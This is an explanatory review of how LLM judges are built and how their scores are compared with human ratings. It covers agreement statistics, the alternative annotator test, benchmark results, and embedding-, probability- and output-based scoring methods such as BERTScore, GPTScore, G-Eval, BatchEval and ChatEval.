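# LLM-as-a-Judge Methods Compared: Which Families Agree with Human Raters, and What Prompting and Inference Settings Change

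## What is an LLM judge, and how is its agreement with people measured?

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that grades text, usually from another language model. The judge receives a question, one or two answers and some criteria, and returns a score, a label such as "pass" or "fail", or a choice between two answers. Developers use judges to compare models and check a new version against an old one. Researchers also use them to label data that people previously labeled by hand.

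Human ratings remain the reference, but they are slow and expensive to collect. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had nine annotators score each of 300 short answers to check two judges, for a total of 2,700 ratings. Few teams can repeat that each time a model changes. Software can do part of the work. A unit test runs a piece of code and checks its output, and a script can compare the final number in a maths solution with the right one. But there is no answer key for the quality of an open-ended answer, as Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) point out in *AltRA-Test*, and human judgment defines what counts as correct.

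Older automatic metrics avoid the problem by comparing a text with a reference answer, usually one that a person wrote. BLEU measures what share of the text's word sequences also occur in the reference. ROUGE, a family of metrics for summaries, mostly measures how much of the reference appears in the text. ChrF++ counts shared character sequences as well as shared words and word pairs, so it gives some credit for the same word with a different ending. All of these metrics reward similar wording rather than similar meaning. If the reference is "The drug lowers blood pressure", the wrong answer "The drug raises blood pressure" shares four of its five words, while the correct answer "This medicine reduces hypertension" shares none.

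A language model can recognise a paraphrase, and the prompt asking it to judge a text can be very short. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) uses one that contains part of a telephone conversation. One speaker talks about playing ball for four years in college, and the other replies, "I also like The Cosby Show". The prompt asks the judge to rate "how plausible is it that the last response belongs to the dialogue" from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely), and to answer with only the number. The score here is the number the judge writes, whereas other families of methods take it from the probabilities a model assigns to words or from its internal representations of a text.

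### Measures of agreement

Suppose people and a judge have scored the same answers. The simplest measure is exact agreement, the share of answers on which the two scores are identical. Mean absolute error is the average size of the gap between the two scores, in points on the scale.

Most papers report a correlation instead. Pearson correlation measures how nearly the pairs of scores lie on a rising straight line. With $h_i$ for the human score of answer $i$, $j_i$ for the judge's score and a bar for an average, it is

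$$r = \frac{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)(j_i-\bar j)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i (j_i-\bar j)^2}}$$

The result runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. The formula subtracts each side's own average, so being uniformly harsher than people doesn't lower a judge's correlation. For example, if people score four answers 2, 3, 4 and 5 and a judge scores them 1, 2, 3 and 4, the averages are 3.5 and 2.5, and the deviations on both sides are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The top and bottom of the fraction are both 5, so the correlation is 1, even though exact agreement is zero and the mean absolute error is one point. The judge ranks the four answers exactly as people do, but if an answer needs at least 4 to pass, people pass two answers and the judge passes one.

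Spearman correlation is Pearson correlation computed on ranks, so it depends only on how the judge and people order the answers. Kendall correlation also depends only on order, but it is calculated from pairs of answers. It is the number of pairs that the judge and people order the same way, minus the number they order differently, divided by the total number of pairs, with an adjustment for ties. The two measures can give different figures for the same data, so it is unwise to compare a Spearman figure from one paper with a Kendall figure from another. If the judge in the example had scored the answers 1, 3, 2 and 4, with one neighbouring pair the wrong way round, Spearman would be 0.8 and Kendall 0.67.

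For labels such as "pass" and "fail" the usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects exact agreement for luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Suppose people pass 90 answers out of 100 and the judge passes all 100. They agree on 90, so $p_o = 0.9$. Chance agreement is $p_e = 0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.9$, so kappa is 0. This score correctly reflects that the judge cannot tell good answers from bad ones, which the 90% agreement rate obscures.

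Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction and can be used with more than two raters. It compares the disagreement among raters with the disagreement expected if their ratings were assigned to items at random. An alpha of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. It can also handle missing ratings and ordered scales, where a 4 against a 5 is a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5.

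Agreement with people is different from consistency, since a judge can repeat the same mistake every time. Tiwari ran each of two small open judges three times on every answer. Llama-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, on a scale of 0 to 100, yet its Pearson correlation with the human average was only 0.275, and it scored 23 points too high on average. Qwen2.5-7B was slightly less consistent but correlated slightly better with the human average, at 0.340. The nine annotators correlated with one another at 0.967, so noisy human scores cannot explain the judges' low correlations. Both judges are small by current standards, and the answers came from GPT-2, a very weak model, so the exact figures probably don't generalize far.

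### Why agreement between people is the yardstick

Whether a correlation of 0.6 with human ratings is good depends on how much people agree with one another, which varies widely from task to task. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) uses ten datasets with several annotators each. Pairs of annotators gave the same label 86% of the time when they marked the sentiment of restaurant reviews, 66% when experts compared two chatbot conversations, and 33% when crowdworkers chose among 16 ways in which two words might be related. A judge that agrees with people 65% of the time would do much worse than a human annotator on the reviews, about as well as an expert on the conversations, and much better than a crowdworker on the word pairs.

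Where no answer key exists, agreement among human annotators is also the main evidence that there is anything to measure. If independent annotators agree clearly above chance, their labels contain some shared signal that a judge can get right or wrong. Omar and colleagues recommend an alpha of at least 0.2 among annotators before testing a judge as their replacement. Most of their datasets of human preferences between generated outputs fall below that threshold.

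A judge's measured agreement with people depends on which people it is compared with. SummEval is a set of 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles, with separate ratings from three experts and five crowdworkers. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) scored the summaries with Qwen2.5 models of six sizes. The largest model's scores correlated with the experts' ratings at 0.43 to 0.61, depending on the quality being rated, and with the crowdworkers' ratings at 0.03 to 0.07. The experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' no better than the model's scores did. Yet each crowdworker's ratings correlated with those of the rest of the panel at about 0.62, so they were not random. They varied with the source article but hardly at all with the system that wrote the summary.

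These results come from one dataset and one family of models, and the panels followed different procedures, with the experts seeing each other's first scores before a second round. The data don't show which panel was right. Still, the same judge looks sound or useless depending on the panel, so a figure for "agreement with humans" means little unless readers know who the humans were. Bavaresco and colleagues also warn that people and judges may agree because they share a bias.

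### The alternative annotator test

Reporting human agreement next to the judge's agreement helps, but readers still have to decide for themselves whether the judge agrees well enough. Calderon and colleagues turned the comparison into a statistical test with a yes-or-no result. The test leaves out one human annotator and compares how well the LLM and that person represent the remaining annotators. It needs at least three annotators and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items.

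1. Leave out annotator $j$. On each item, score how well the LLM's label matches the labels of the remaining annotators, and do the same for the label of the person left out. For categories the score is the share of remaining annotators who chose the same label. For numerical ratings it is the root mean squared error with its sign reversed, so that higher is better.
2. Compute $\rho_j^f$, the share of items on which the LLM matches the others at least as well as the person does, and $\rho_j^h$, the share on which the person matches them at least as well as the LLM does. A tie counts for both.
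3. Use a paired t-test to see whether $\rho_j^f > \rho_j^h - \varepsilon$. The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects the fact that an LLM is much cheaper than a person.
4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests at once (the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure).
5. Compute the winning rate $\omega$, the share of annotators against whom the LLM won. If $\omega$ is at least 0.5, the LLM passes.

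The result depends heavily on the allowance $\varepsilon$. Suppose that over 100 items the LLM and the left-out person tie on 70, the LLM does better on 14 and the person does better on 16. Then $\rho_j^f$ is 0.84 and $\rho_j^h$ is 0.86, so the LLM is slightly worse. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the p-value is about 0.07 and the LLM does not win, but with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ it wins easily. The test is rigorous once $\varepsilon$ is chosen, but choosing it is a judgment about costs. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for expert annotators, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers, because expert time costs more and expert labels are more reliable. In their data, nearly every model passed nearly everything when $\varepsilon$ was above 0.3, and nearly everything failed when it was below 0.05.

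They propose comparing judges by a different figure, the average of $\rho_j^f$ over all annotators. It estimates the probability that the LLM's label is at least as good as a randomly chosen annotator's, and it does not depend on $\varepsilon$.

They ran the test on six models from 2024 with plain prompts, though other prompts changed some of the verdicts. All six passed on star ratings for restaurant reviews, and none passed on SummEval or on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations. The results for GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, show why raw accuracy can't determine whether a model passes. GPT-4o matched the majority label on only 38% of the word pairs but barely passed, with a winning rate of exactly 0.5. On MT-Bench it matched the majority on 68% of the comparisons and failed, beating none of the three experts. The small sample, about 82 items per expert, may have contributed to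 the MT-Bench failure.

On SummEval, Mistral-7B, a small open model, had the lowest Pearson correlation with the experts (0.12, against 0.54 for GPT-4o) but the highest average advantage (0.62, against 0.48). The mismatch comes from one of the four qualities the experts rated, consistency with the source article. The experts gave the top score for consistency 89% of the time, and Mistral was the only model that gave it similarly often. Calderon and colleagues treat this as a kind of alignment that correlation misses, but it also looks much like the judge that passes everything. They offer a reweighted version of their method for lopsided labels, which is probably the better choice for such data.

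The original test also requires the same people to label every item, which rarely happens in crowdsourced data. Omar and colleagues, who include all three inventors of the test, removed that requirement. Their version draws three human ratings for each item, swaps one for the LLM's rating, and computes Krippendorff's alpha for the panel before and after the swap. It repeats this over many random resamples of the items. The LLM passes if, in at least 95% of the resamples, the swap increases disagreement by less than a tenth of its original level.

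The images in one dataset have known labels, which allowed a check against the truth. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average annotator, eight passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is encouraging, though labelling small images is very different from grading essays.

### How far agreement varies by task

The broadest early survey of judges is JUDGE-BENCH, which Bavaresco and colleagues assembled from 20 existing datasets with more than 70,000 human-rated items. The items include grammar, translation, summaries, dialogue, reasoning and safety. They tested 11 models from 2024, mostly with the instructions given to the human raters. They used greedy decoding, in which a model always takes its most probable next word. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa for labels and Spearman correlation for graded scores. Where individual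 human ratings were available, they estimated an upper bound on agreement from how well a single rater agrees with the pooled ratings.

The table gives part of the results for the six models that nearly always returned a usable answer.

| What the judge rated | Dataset | Measure | GPT-4o | Range over six models | Human upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which output follows the instruction | LLMBar, natural | kappa | 0.84 | 0.54 to 0.84 | not available |
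| The same, with outputs built to fool a judge | LLMBar, adversarial | kappa | 0.58 | 0.06 to 0.58 | not available |
| Factual consistency of summaries | QAGS | kappa | 0.72 | 0.13 to 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Soundness of logical reasoning | Inferential strategies | kappa | 0.42 | −0.02 to 0.42 | 1.0 |
| Safety of chatbot replies | DICES-990 | kappa | −0.24 | −0.24 to −0.09 | 0.27 |
| Solutions to school maths problems | ROSCOE-GSM8K | Spearman | 0.82 | 0.68 to 0.83 | not available |
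| Quality of recipes | Recipe-generation | Spearman | 0.78 | 0.32 to 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Plausibility of a reply in a written dialogue | Dailydialog | Spearman | 0.69 | 0.52 to 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Quality of chatbot replies | Topical Chat | Spearman | 0.26 | 0.13 to 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Chinese-to-English translation | WMT 2023 | Spearman | 0.17 | 0.14 to 0.19 | not available |

GPT-4o averaged a kappa of 0.28 over the labelling tasks, but the standard deviation was 0.32, so the average is almost useless for predicting agreement on another task. Agreement also varied by model, and no model was best on every task. On SummEval, for example, GPT-4o reached 0.35 and the open model Mixtral-8x22B reached 0.54.

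Some of the lowest scores are partly due to how the models responded or were scored, rather than to poor judgment. On DICES, the models tended to answer "unsafe" or "unsure" rather than "safe", which pushed kappa below zero. On a set of medical questions, they often gave advice or an explanation instead of a rating. Bavaresco and colleagues replaced each unusable answer with a random one, and kappa on that set was near zero for every model.

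The upper bounds are also imperfect, because each compares a rater with an average that includes that rater's own scores. Three raters with unrelated scores would still correlate at about 0.58 with their shared average, because each supplies a third of it. The bound for Topical Chat is 0.56, and Krippendorff's alpha among its raters is 0.08, so the weak results on that dataset probably reflect the quality of the ratings at least as much as that of the judges. A judge can also exceed the bound, as GPT-4o did on recipe quality.

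Across the models, agreement with people was higher on human-written text than on machine-generated text, which is a problem because judges mostly grade machine-generated text. On graded scores, the models also agreed more with non-experts than with experts, the opposite of what Narayanan later found on SummEval. The two findings need not conflict. In JUDGE-BENCH, the expert and non-expert ratings mostly come from different datasets, so the task changes along with the raters, whereas Narayanan compared both groups on the same summaries.

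All these models are now old. Newer ones do better, but their performance still varies between tasks. Omar and colleagues tested 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6, on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairs, or in 95 when each used its best prompt. With the best prompts, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets, and the best open model, Gemma-3-12B, passed on 8 of 17.

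On SummEval, replacing one human rating with Gemini 3.1 Pro's raised the panel's alpha from 0.60 to 0.65. Safety ratings remained hard. On a smaller DICES set, the same replacement lowered alpha from 0.20 to 0.14. Every text model passed on restaurant reviews, but none passed on the Loneliness dataset, where the human raters agreed almost perfectly, with an alpha of 0.90, and the best model lowered the panel's alpha to 0.61.

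## How does each family of methods produce a score?

A language model converts each token (a word or a piece of a word) into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. From the vectors it computes a probability for every possible next token, and it writes by picking one token after another. *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) classifies judging methods by which of these steps the score comes from. Embedding-based methods compare vectors. Probability-based methods use the probability of the text under evaluation. Output-based methods ask the model for a judgment and take the score from what it writes.

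*LLM-based NLG Evaluation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of about 100 works, groups the methods a little differently. It combines methods based on embeddings and probabilities as "LLM-derived metrics", separates prompted judges from fine-tuned ones, and adds a category for evaluation shared between people and models. Fine-tuned judges learn from examples of judgments but write out their verdicts, so Wang and colleagues count them as output-based. Probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, don't fit neatly into either scheme.

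The same blood pressure example illustrates all three families. A patient asks what a drug does, and the reference answer is "The drug lowers blood pressure". The answer to score is a correct paraphrase, "This medicine reduces hypertension", and it is compared with a wrong answer, "The drug raises blood pressure". All similarities, probabilities and scores for these sentences are invented only to show the arithmetic, and each word counts as one token.

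### Embedding-based methods

Older embedding models had one fixed vector for each word. BERT, a Google model from 2018, produces a vector for each word that depends on the words around it, so "pressure" has one vector in "blood pressure" and another in "peer pressure". *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) uses these vectors to compare an answer with a reference.

1. Run the reference and the answer through the model separately, which gives one vector per token.
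2. Compute the cosine similarity of every reference token with every answer token. For vectors $\mathbf a$ and $\mathbf b$ this is $\mathbf a\cdot\mathbf b$ divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.
3. For each reference token, take its highest similarity to any answer token. The average of these is the recall, which measures how much of the reference the answer covers.
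4. For each answer token, take its highest similarity to any reference token. The average of these is the precision, which measures how much of the answer has a counterpart in the reference.
5. Combine the two into an $F_1$ score.

With $x$ for the reference and $\hat x$ for the answer, the formulas are

$$R=\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_i\max_j\cos(\mathbf x_i,\hat{\mathbf x}_j)\qquad P=\frac{1}{|\hat x|}\sum_j\max_i\cos(\mathbf x_i,\hat{\mathbf x}_j)\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

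Suppose the similarities for the correct answer are these:

| Reference word | This | medicine | reduces | hypertension |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| drug | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| lowers | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| blood | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| pressure | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.75 |

Recall is the average of the highest value in each of the five rows, which is 0.80. Precision is the average of the highest value in each of the four columns, which is 0.825. The resulting $F_1$ is 0.81.

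Zhang and colleagues offer two common refinements. The first weights each token by its inverse document frequency (idf), the negative logarithm of the share of reference sentences that contain it. Without this weighting, "The" and "This" contribute as much here as "lowers" and "reduces", although they convey almost nothing about the drug. If "the" occurs in 90 of 100 references, its weight is about 0.1, while a word that occurs in two of them has a weight of 3.9. The second refinement rescales the scores, which fall in a narrow range because even unrelated sentences have fairly similar vectors. It replaces each score $s$ with $(s-b)/(1-b)$, where the baseline $b$ is the average score of a million random sentence pairs. This makes the numbers easier to read but leaves the ranking of answers unchanged.

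BERTScore can score the rival answer too highly because words with opposite meanings often appear in the same contexts, so their vectors can be close. If "raises" and "lowers" have a similarity of 0.85 and the four shared words have similarities of 0.97, the wrong answer gets an $F_1$ of 0.95 and scores higher than the correct one. BERTScore can match a paraphrase that BLEU would miss, but, as Wang and colleagues point out, it still measures resemblance to the reference.

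BERTScore also lets one answer word serve as the best match for any number of reference words. Zhao, Peyrard and colleagues (2019), in *MoverScore*, instead treat the comparison as a transport problem. Each answer token holds a share of a fixed total weight, each reference token needs a share of the same total, and the method looks for the cheapest way to move the weight from one text to the other:

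$$\text{cost}=\min_{F\ge 0}\sum_{i,j}F_{ij}\,C_{ij}\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\sum_j F_{ij}=f_i,\quad\sum_i F_{ij}=g_j$$

Here $C_{ij}$ is the distance between the vectors of answer token $i$ and reference token $j$, and $F_{ij}$ is the weight moved between them. The token weights $f_i$ (answer) and $g_j$ (reference) come from idf and sum to 1 within each text. The sum of $C_{ij}F_{ij}$ over all token pairs is low when the texts are close, so the score is the negative of that sum.

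In the example, suppose "This" and "The" have no weight. In the answer, "medicine" and "reduces" have weights of 0.3 each and "hypertension" has 0.4. In the reference, "drug" and "lowers" have 0.3 each and "blood" and "pressure" have 0.2 each. All the weight of "medicine" moves to "drug", at a distance of 0.5, and all the weight of "reduces" moves to "lowers", at 0.4. The weight of "hypertension" is split equally between "blood", at 0.8, and "pressure", at 0.7. Multiplying each weight moved by its distance and adding the results gives 0.15 + 0.12 + 0.16 + 0.14 = 0.57. No other way of moving the weight gives a lower total, because every reference word receives its weight from the nearest answer word.

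The constraint matters when an answer includes content that the reference lacks. If the answer also claimed that the medicine cures baldness, the extra words would carry weight that had to move to distant words in the reference. In BERTScore, the same addition would lower precision and leave recall almost unchanged. Zhao and colleagues show that BERTScore's precision and recall are special cases of their scheme in which the flow is fixed in advance rather than optimised. They also apply the method to pairs of words and to whole sentences. They combine vectors from BERT's last five layers, whereas Zhang and colleagues choose the single best layer on a validation set.

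Some embedding methods don't need a reference. Gao and colleagues describe one by Es and colleagues (2023) for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. A language model reads the answer and writes several questions that the answer might be responding to. The score is the average cosine similarity between those questions and the user's question. It measures whether the answer is relevant, but not whether it is true. If a user asked how a drug affects blood pressure, "The drug raises blood pressure" would score well even if it were false.

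### Probability-based methods

A generative model can assign a probability to any text, including text it did not write. The evaluator feeds in a prompt followed by the answer, and reads off how probable each answer token was, given everything before it. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole answer. Since such products quickly become tiny, methods add up logarithms instead, and usually divide by the number of tokens $m$:

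$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\log p(h_t\mid h_{<t},\ \text{prompt})$$

Here $h_t$ is token $t$ of the answer and $h_{<t}$ is the tokens before it. The score is at most 0, and a score nearer 0 means a more probable text. If the prompt contains only the patient's question and the four words of the correct answer have probabilities of 0.10, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.40, the logarithms add up to −6.21 and the score is their average, −1.55. Some researchers instead use perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the negative of the score, or $e^{1.55} \approx 4.7$ here.

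In *GPTScore*, Fu, Ng and colleagues (2023) build a flexible method on this idea. They give the model a task description and a definition of the quality they want to measure, and instruct it to generate a text with that quality rather than to judge one. To measure the fluency of a summary, they use the prompt "Generate a fluent and grammatical summary for the following text", followed by the article. The score is the log-probability of the existing summary as the continuation. Changing the definition in the prompt gives a score for a different quality, and Fu and colleagues cover 22 qualities this way. They assume that a model given these instructions will assign a higher probability to a text that follows them well.

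The prompt can contain either the source material or a reference answer. Fu and colleagues use whichever the human raters saw, which for most of their datasets was the source. The choice can change the score a lot. A reference in the prompt already contains the meaning of the answer, so the same four words might have probabilities of 0.20, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.80. That would raise the score from −1.55 to −0.80 although the answer is the same, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

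A published "GPTScore" figure also depends on how tokens are weighted and whether the calculation follows the paper or its code. Fu and colleagues define the score as a weighted sum over tokens and give every token equal weight. If that weight is 1, the score penalises length, so a text of eight tokens scores twice as low as a text of four tokens with the same average log-probability. A weight of $1/m$, where $m$ is the number of tokens, removes this penalty. Gao and colleagues write the formula as a plain sum, whereas Wang and colleagues describe it as an average. Wang and colleagues also found that the published code differs from the paper, because it takes the harmonic mean of the log-probability of the answer given the reference and that of the reference given the answer. They followed the code, so their version needs a reference, while the version in the paper can do without one. They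 also added the source to both prompts.

With only the question in the prompt, the rival answer's five words might have probabilities of 0.50, 0.60, 0.05, 0.90 and 0.99. The 0.05 is for "raises", the word that makes the answer wrong. But the other four words are so predictable that the average log-probability is −0.86, which is better than the correct answer's −1.55. The average depends on both how plausible the claim is and how predictable the wording is, so a correct answer in unusual words can score lower than a false one in familiar words.

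One remedy is to look at how the probability changes when the model gets more information. Jia, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-shot Faithfulness Evaluation for Text Summarization with Foundation Language Model*, do this to check whether a summary $Y$ is faithful to its source $X$. Their metric, FFLM, combines three comparisons:

- The probability of the summary with the source in front of it, against its probability with nothing in front of it. A source that supports the summary should make it more probable.
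- The probability of the source with the summary in front of it, against its probability alone. A faithful summary should make the source more probable.
- The probability of the summary given the source, against its probability given the source and a copy of the summary itself. If the source already supports the summary, the copy adds little. If it doesn't, the copy raises the probability a great deal.

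For a summary of $m$ tokens $y_i$, the formulas for the first and third comparisons are

$$\Delta_Y^{\text{prior}}=\frac1m\sum_i e^{p(y_i\mid X)}\big[\log p(y_i\mid X)-\log p(y_i)\big]$$

$$\Delta_Y^{\text{cond}}=\frac1m\sum_i e^{p(y_i\mid X)}\big[\log p(y_i\mid X)-\log p(y_i\mid Y,X)\big]$$

Each probability also depends on the earlier tokens of the summary, which the notation leaves out. The second comparison, $\Delta_X^{\text{prior}}$, has the same form as the first with $X$ and $Y$ exchanged. The final score is a weighted sum, $\alpha\Delta_Y^{\text{prior}}+\beta\Delta_X^{\text{prior}}+\delta\Delta_Y^{\text{cond}}$. Jia and colleagues set the weights to 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 when rating faithfulness on a scale. They tune them on validation data when the task is only to detect unfaithful summaries.

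Suppose the source in the example is a leaflet reporting that blood pressure fell among patients who took the drug. The word "reduces" might have a probability of 0.05 without the leaflet, 0.40 with it, and 0.80 with the leaflet and a copy of the answer. It would then contribute 3.1 to the first sum and −1.0 to the third. "Raises" might also have a probability of 0.05 without the leaflet, but 0.01 with it and 0.70 with the leaflet and the copy. It would contribute −1.6 to the first sum and −4.3 to the third. Comparing the conditions cancels much of the effect of familiar wording, because a word that is predictable even without the leaflet has a high probability in every condition.

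Jia and colleagues meant the logarithm and the factor $e^{p}$ to emphasize improbable tokens, where unfaithful content tends to be. The logarithm does this, but the factor, as they define it, emphasizes probable tokens, because it grows from 1 for a very improbable token to about 2.7 for a nearly certain one. Gao and colleagues describe a related method for stories, DeltaScore, which deliberately damages a text and measures how far its probability falls.

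### Output-based methods

With a prompted judge, the evaluator writes a prompt, the model generates a judgment, and a short program finds the score in it, so no formula is needed. The prompt contains the question, the answer and the criteria, and can also include a reference, a description of each score or a list of steps to follow. Gao and colleagues note that such prompts look much like the guidelines for human annotators. For example, one prompt in the next family of frameworks includes the instruction to "keep this document open while reviewing".

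The setup that Wang and colleagues call "vanilla" is typical. They had models translate, write and summarise code, and asked judges such as GPT-4o to grade the results. The prompt contained the original instruction, the response and two qualities to grade, such as readability and consistency with the source code. Using greedy decoding, the judge scored each quality and then gave an overall score. A program searched the judge's output for patterns such as "Overall: X" and kept only the number. In the running example, the judge might write that the answer is accurate and brief but uses a medical term the patient may not know, and end with "Overall: 4". The program would then record a score of 4.

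Score extraction can fail, and how a study handles failures affects its results. Wang and colleagues assigned −1 when they found no valid score, which is well below any score a judge would normally give. A judge that often ignores the format therefore looks worse than its judgments warrant. Bavaresco and colleagues substituted random answers, which pulls agreement towards zero. Gao and colleagues report that the problem has almost disappeared with more capable models.

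Besides prompts that ask for a number, Gao and colleagues list prompts that ask for the better of two texts, a ranking of several, a yes or no answer to a question such as whether a summary is faithful, or a list of errors in set categories. Embedding-based and probability-based methods normally have to score each text separately before they can compare two.

A written judgment can also include an explanation. In one of Wang and colleagues' cases, a C program produced random numbers from its own formula and a fixed starting value, but the Python translation called a standard library function instead. GPT-4o gave the translation 3 out of 5, close to the human average of 3.25, and explained that the original number generator was gone. It missed a smaller error in the range of the numbers. In another case, GPT-4o gave 5 out of 5 to a summary with a human average of 2.75. The summary described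 a piece of code step by step, and GPT-4o praised details that the task had asked to leave out. The explanation was useful because it showed where GPT-4o had gone wrong, but a reader who saw only the explanation could easily have found it convincing.

### Three frameworks: G-Eval, BatchEval and ChatEval

A framework changes the procedure for using a model but not the model's weights. Of the three frameworks here, G-Eval repeats or weights the same judgment. From one judgment to the next, BatchEval changes the other texts in the prompt, and ChatEval changes the role the model plays.

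*G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) first gives the model a description of the task and a definition of the quality to be scored, such as the coherence of a summary on a scale from 1 to 5, followed by the words "Evaluation Steps:". The model then writes the steps. For coherence, it wrote three: identify the article's main topic and key points, check whether the summary covers them in a clear and logical order, and assign a score. The prompt for every summary includes these steps and ends with a form in which the model fills in the score.

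The model generates the steps from the task description alone, before the prompt includes a summary. Liu and colleagues call these steps a chain-of-thought, but they are closer to a rubric than to reasoning about the text. When the judge fills in the form, it gives the score immediately.

The other part of G-Eval deals with ties. Liu and colleagues noticed that models usually return whole numbers, even when the prompt asks for decimals, and that one number often dominates. Many texts then share a score although their quality differs. Instead of taking the number the model writes, G-Eval takes the mean of the score distribution:

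$$\text{score}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}p(s_i)\,s_i$$

Suppose the judge assigns the correct answer about the drug a probability of 0.1 for a score of 3, 0.6 for 4 and 0.2 for 5. The remaining 0.1 goes to tokens that are not scores. The formula gives 3.7, which is too low because the missing 0.1 counts as a score of zero. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) avoids this by dividing each probability by the total for the allowed scores, which gives 3.7 / 0.9, or about 4.1. Another answer whose most probable score is also 4 might have a mean of 3.8, so the two would no longer tie.

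GPT-4's token probabilities were not available when Liu and colleagues ran their tests, so they had it fill in the form 20 times and averaged the scores. They used a temperature of 1, at which the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities. If three samples give a score of 3, thirteen give a 4 and four give a 5, the mean is 4.05. This is only an estimate, and with the distribution above, the mean of 20 samples would typically miss the true value by about 0.13 points, enough to reverse the order of two answers of similar quality. The *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (2025) also uses 20 samples at a temperature of 1, with a scale from 0 to 4 and a reference answer in the prompt.

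G-Eval is an output-based method, even when it uses exact probabilities rather than samples, because those are the probabilities of the judge's own verdict, such as "4". GPTScore is probability-based because it uses the probability of the words being judged, such as "medicine" and "reduces". A rare but correct word therefore lowers a GPTScore directly, but it lowers a G-Eval score only if it makes the judge more likely to give a lower score.

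A judge that scores one text at a time can compare it only with the criteria, while people also remember the other texts they have rated. *BatchEval* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2024) therefore puts ten texts in one prompt, each answering a different question. The procedure has five rounds.

1. Divide all the texts at random into batches of ten.
2. For each batch, have the judge write a short analysis of every text, and only then give all ten scores. Decimals are allowed, so two texts that both deserve roughly a 2 can receive 1.8 and 2.2.
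3. Sort the texts by score and cut the list into ten bands, from worst to best. Build new batches with one text from each band, so that every batch contains the full range of quality.
4. Score the new batches and repeat.
5. Average each text's scores over the five rounds.

The answer about the drug might receive 4.2, 4.5, 4.0, 4.4 and 4.3 in five different batches, for a final score of 4.28.

Yuan and colleagues have a mathematical reason for changing the batches. If $\bar s$ is the mean of $N$ scores for a text and $y$ is the human score, then

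$$(\bar s-y)^2=\frac1N\sum_i(s_i-y)^2-\frac1N\sum_i(s_i-\bar s)^2$$

The squared error of the mean score equals the average squared error of the individual scores minus their variance. If people give a text 4 and the judge gives it 3 twice, the mean is off by one point. If the judge instead gives it 3 and 5, each score is still off by one point, but the mean is exactly right. Repeated samples from an identical prompt tend to be alike, and new neighbours make them vary more. More variation doesn't always make the mean more accurate, because a change that spreads the scores can also make each of them less accurate.

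In batch scoring, a text's score depends on the other texts in the collection. The method therefore does not suit systems that must grade each answer as it arrives, and scores from two separate collections may not be comparable. The judge must also be able to handle ten texts at once. With Llama-2-13b, a small open model, Yuan and colleagues saw a benefit only with batches of two or three.

*ChatEval* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) imitates a panel of human raters who talk to each other. The agents are copies of the same model that receive the same task but different role descriptions. By default, there are two agents and two rounds. In each round the agents write in a fixed order, and every message goes into the prompts of the agents that follow. ChatEval then takes a majority vote if the task was to choose between two answers, or averages the scores if the task was to score answers.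 The agents do not have to agree, so if one ended with a 4 for the drug answer and the other with a 5, the result would be 4.5.

Chan and colleagues print a debate about two answers to a question on dealing with stress. The agent named Alice first favoured the more detailed answer. Bob agreed but said the shorter one might be more useful, and Carol rated them equal. In the next round Alice kept her view, while Bob moved towards Carol's. The verdict was a tie, which matched the human label. It is hard to tell from such a transcript whether the later messages reflect new considerations or follow the earlier ones. Two other versions of ChatEval address the order of speaking by having all agents write at the same time within a round. One of them also uses an additional model to summarise the discussion for everyone after each round.

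### What each method needs

The families differ most in the access to a model they require. Embedding-based methods need the model's internal vectors, which are easy to get from a small open model such as BERT but often impossible to get from a closed one. GPTScore and FFLM need the probabilities of tokens already in the prompt. Wang and colleagues ran both on davinci-002, an older OpenAI model, because OpenAI's later models return probabilities only for newly generated tokens. Those probabilities are enough for the exact version of G-Eval but not for GPTScore. As a result, comparisons between families often also compare an old or small model with a much stronger one.

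The scores also use different scales. BERTScore usually lies between 0 and 1, GPTScore lies below 0, and FFLM can take any value. These scores can't be compared directly with a human rating such as 4 out of 5, so researchers have to judge them by their correlation with human ratings. Only output-based methods use the same scale as the human raters, so researchers can also measure their exact agreement and mean absolute error.

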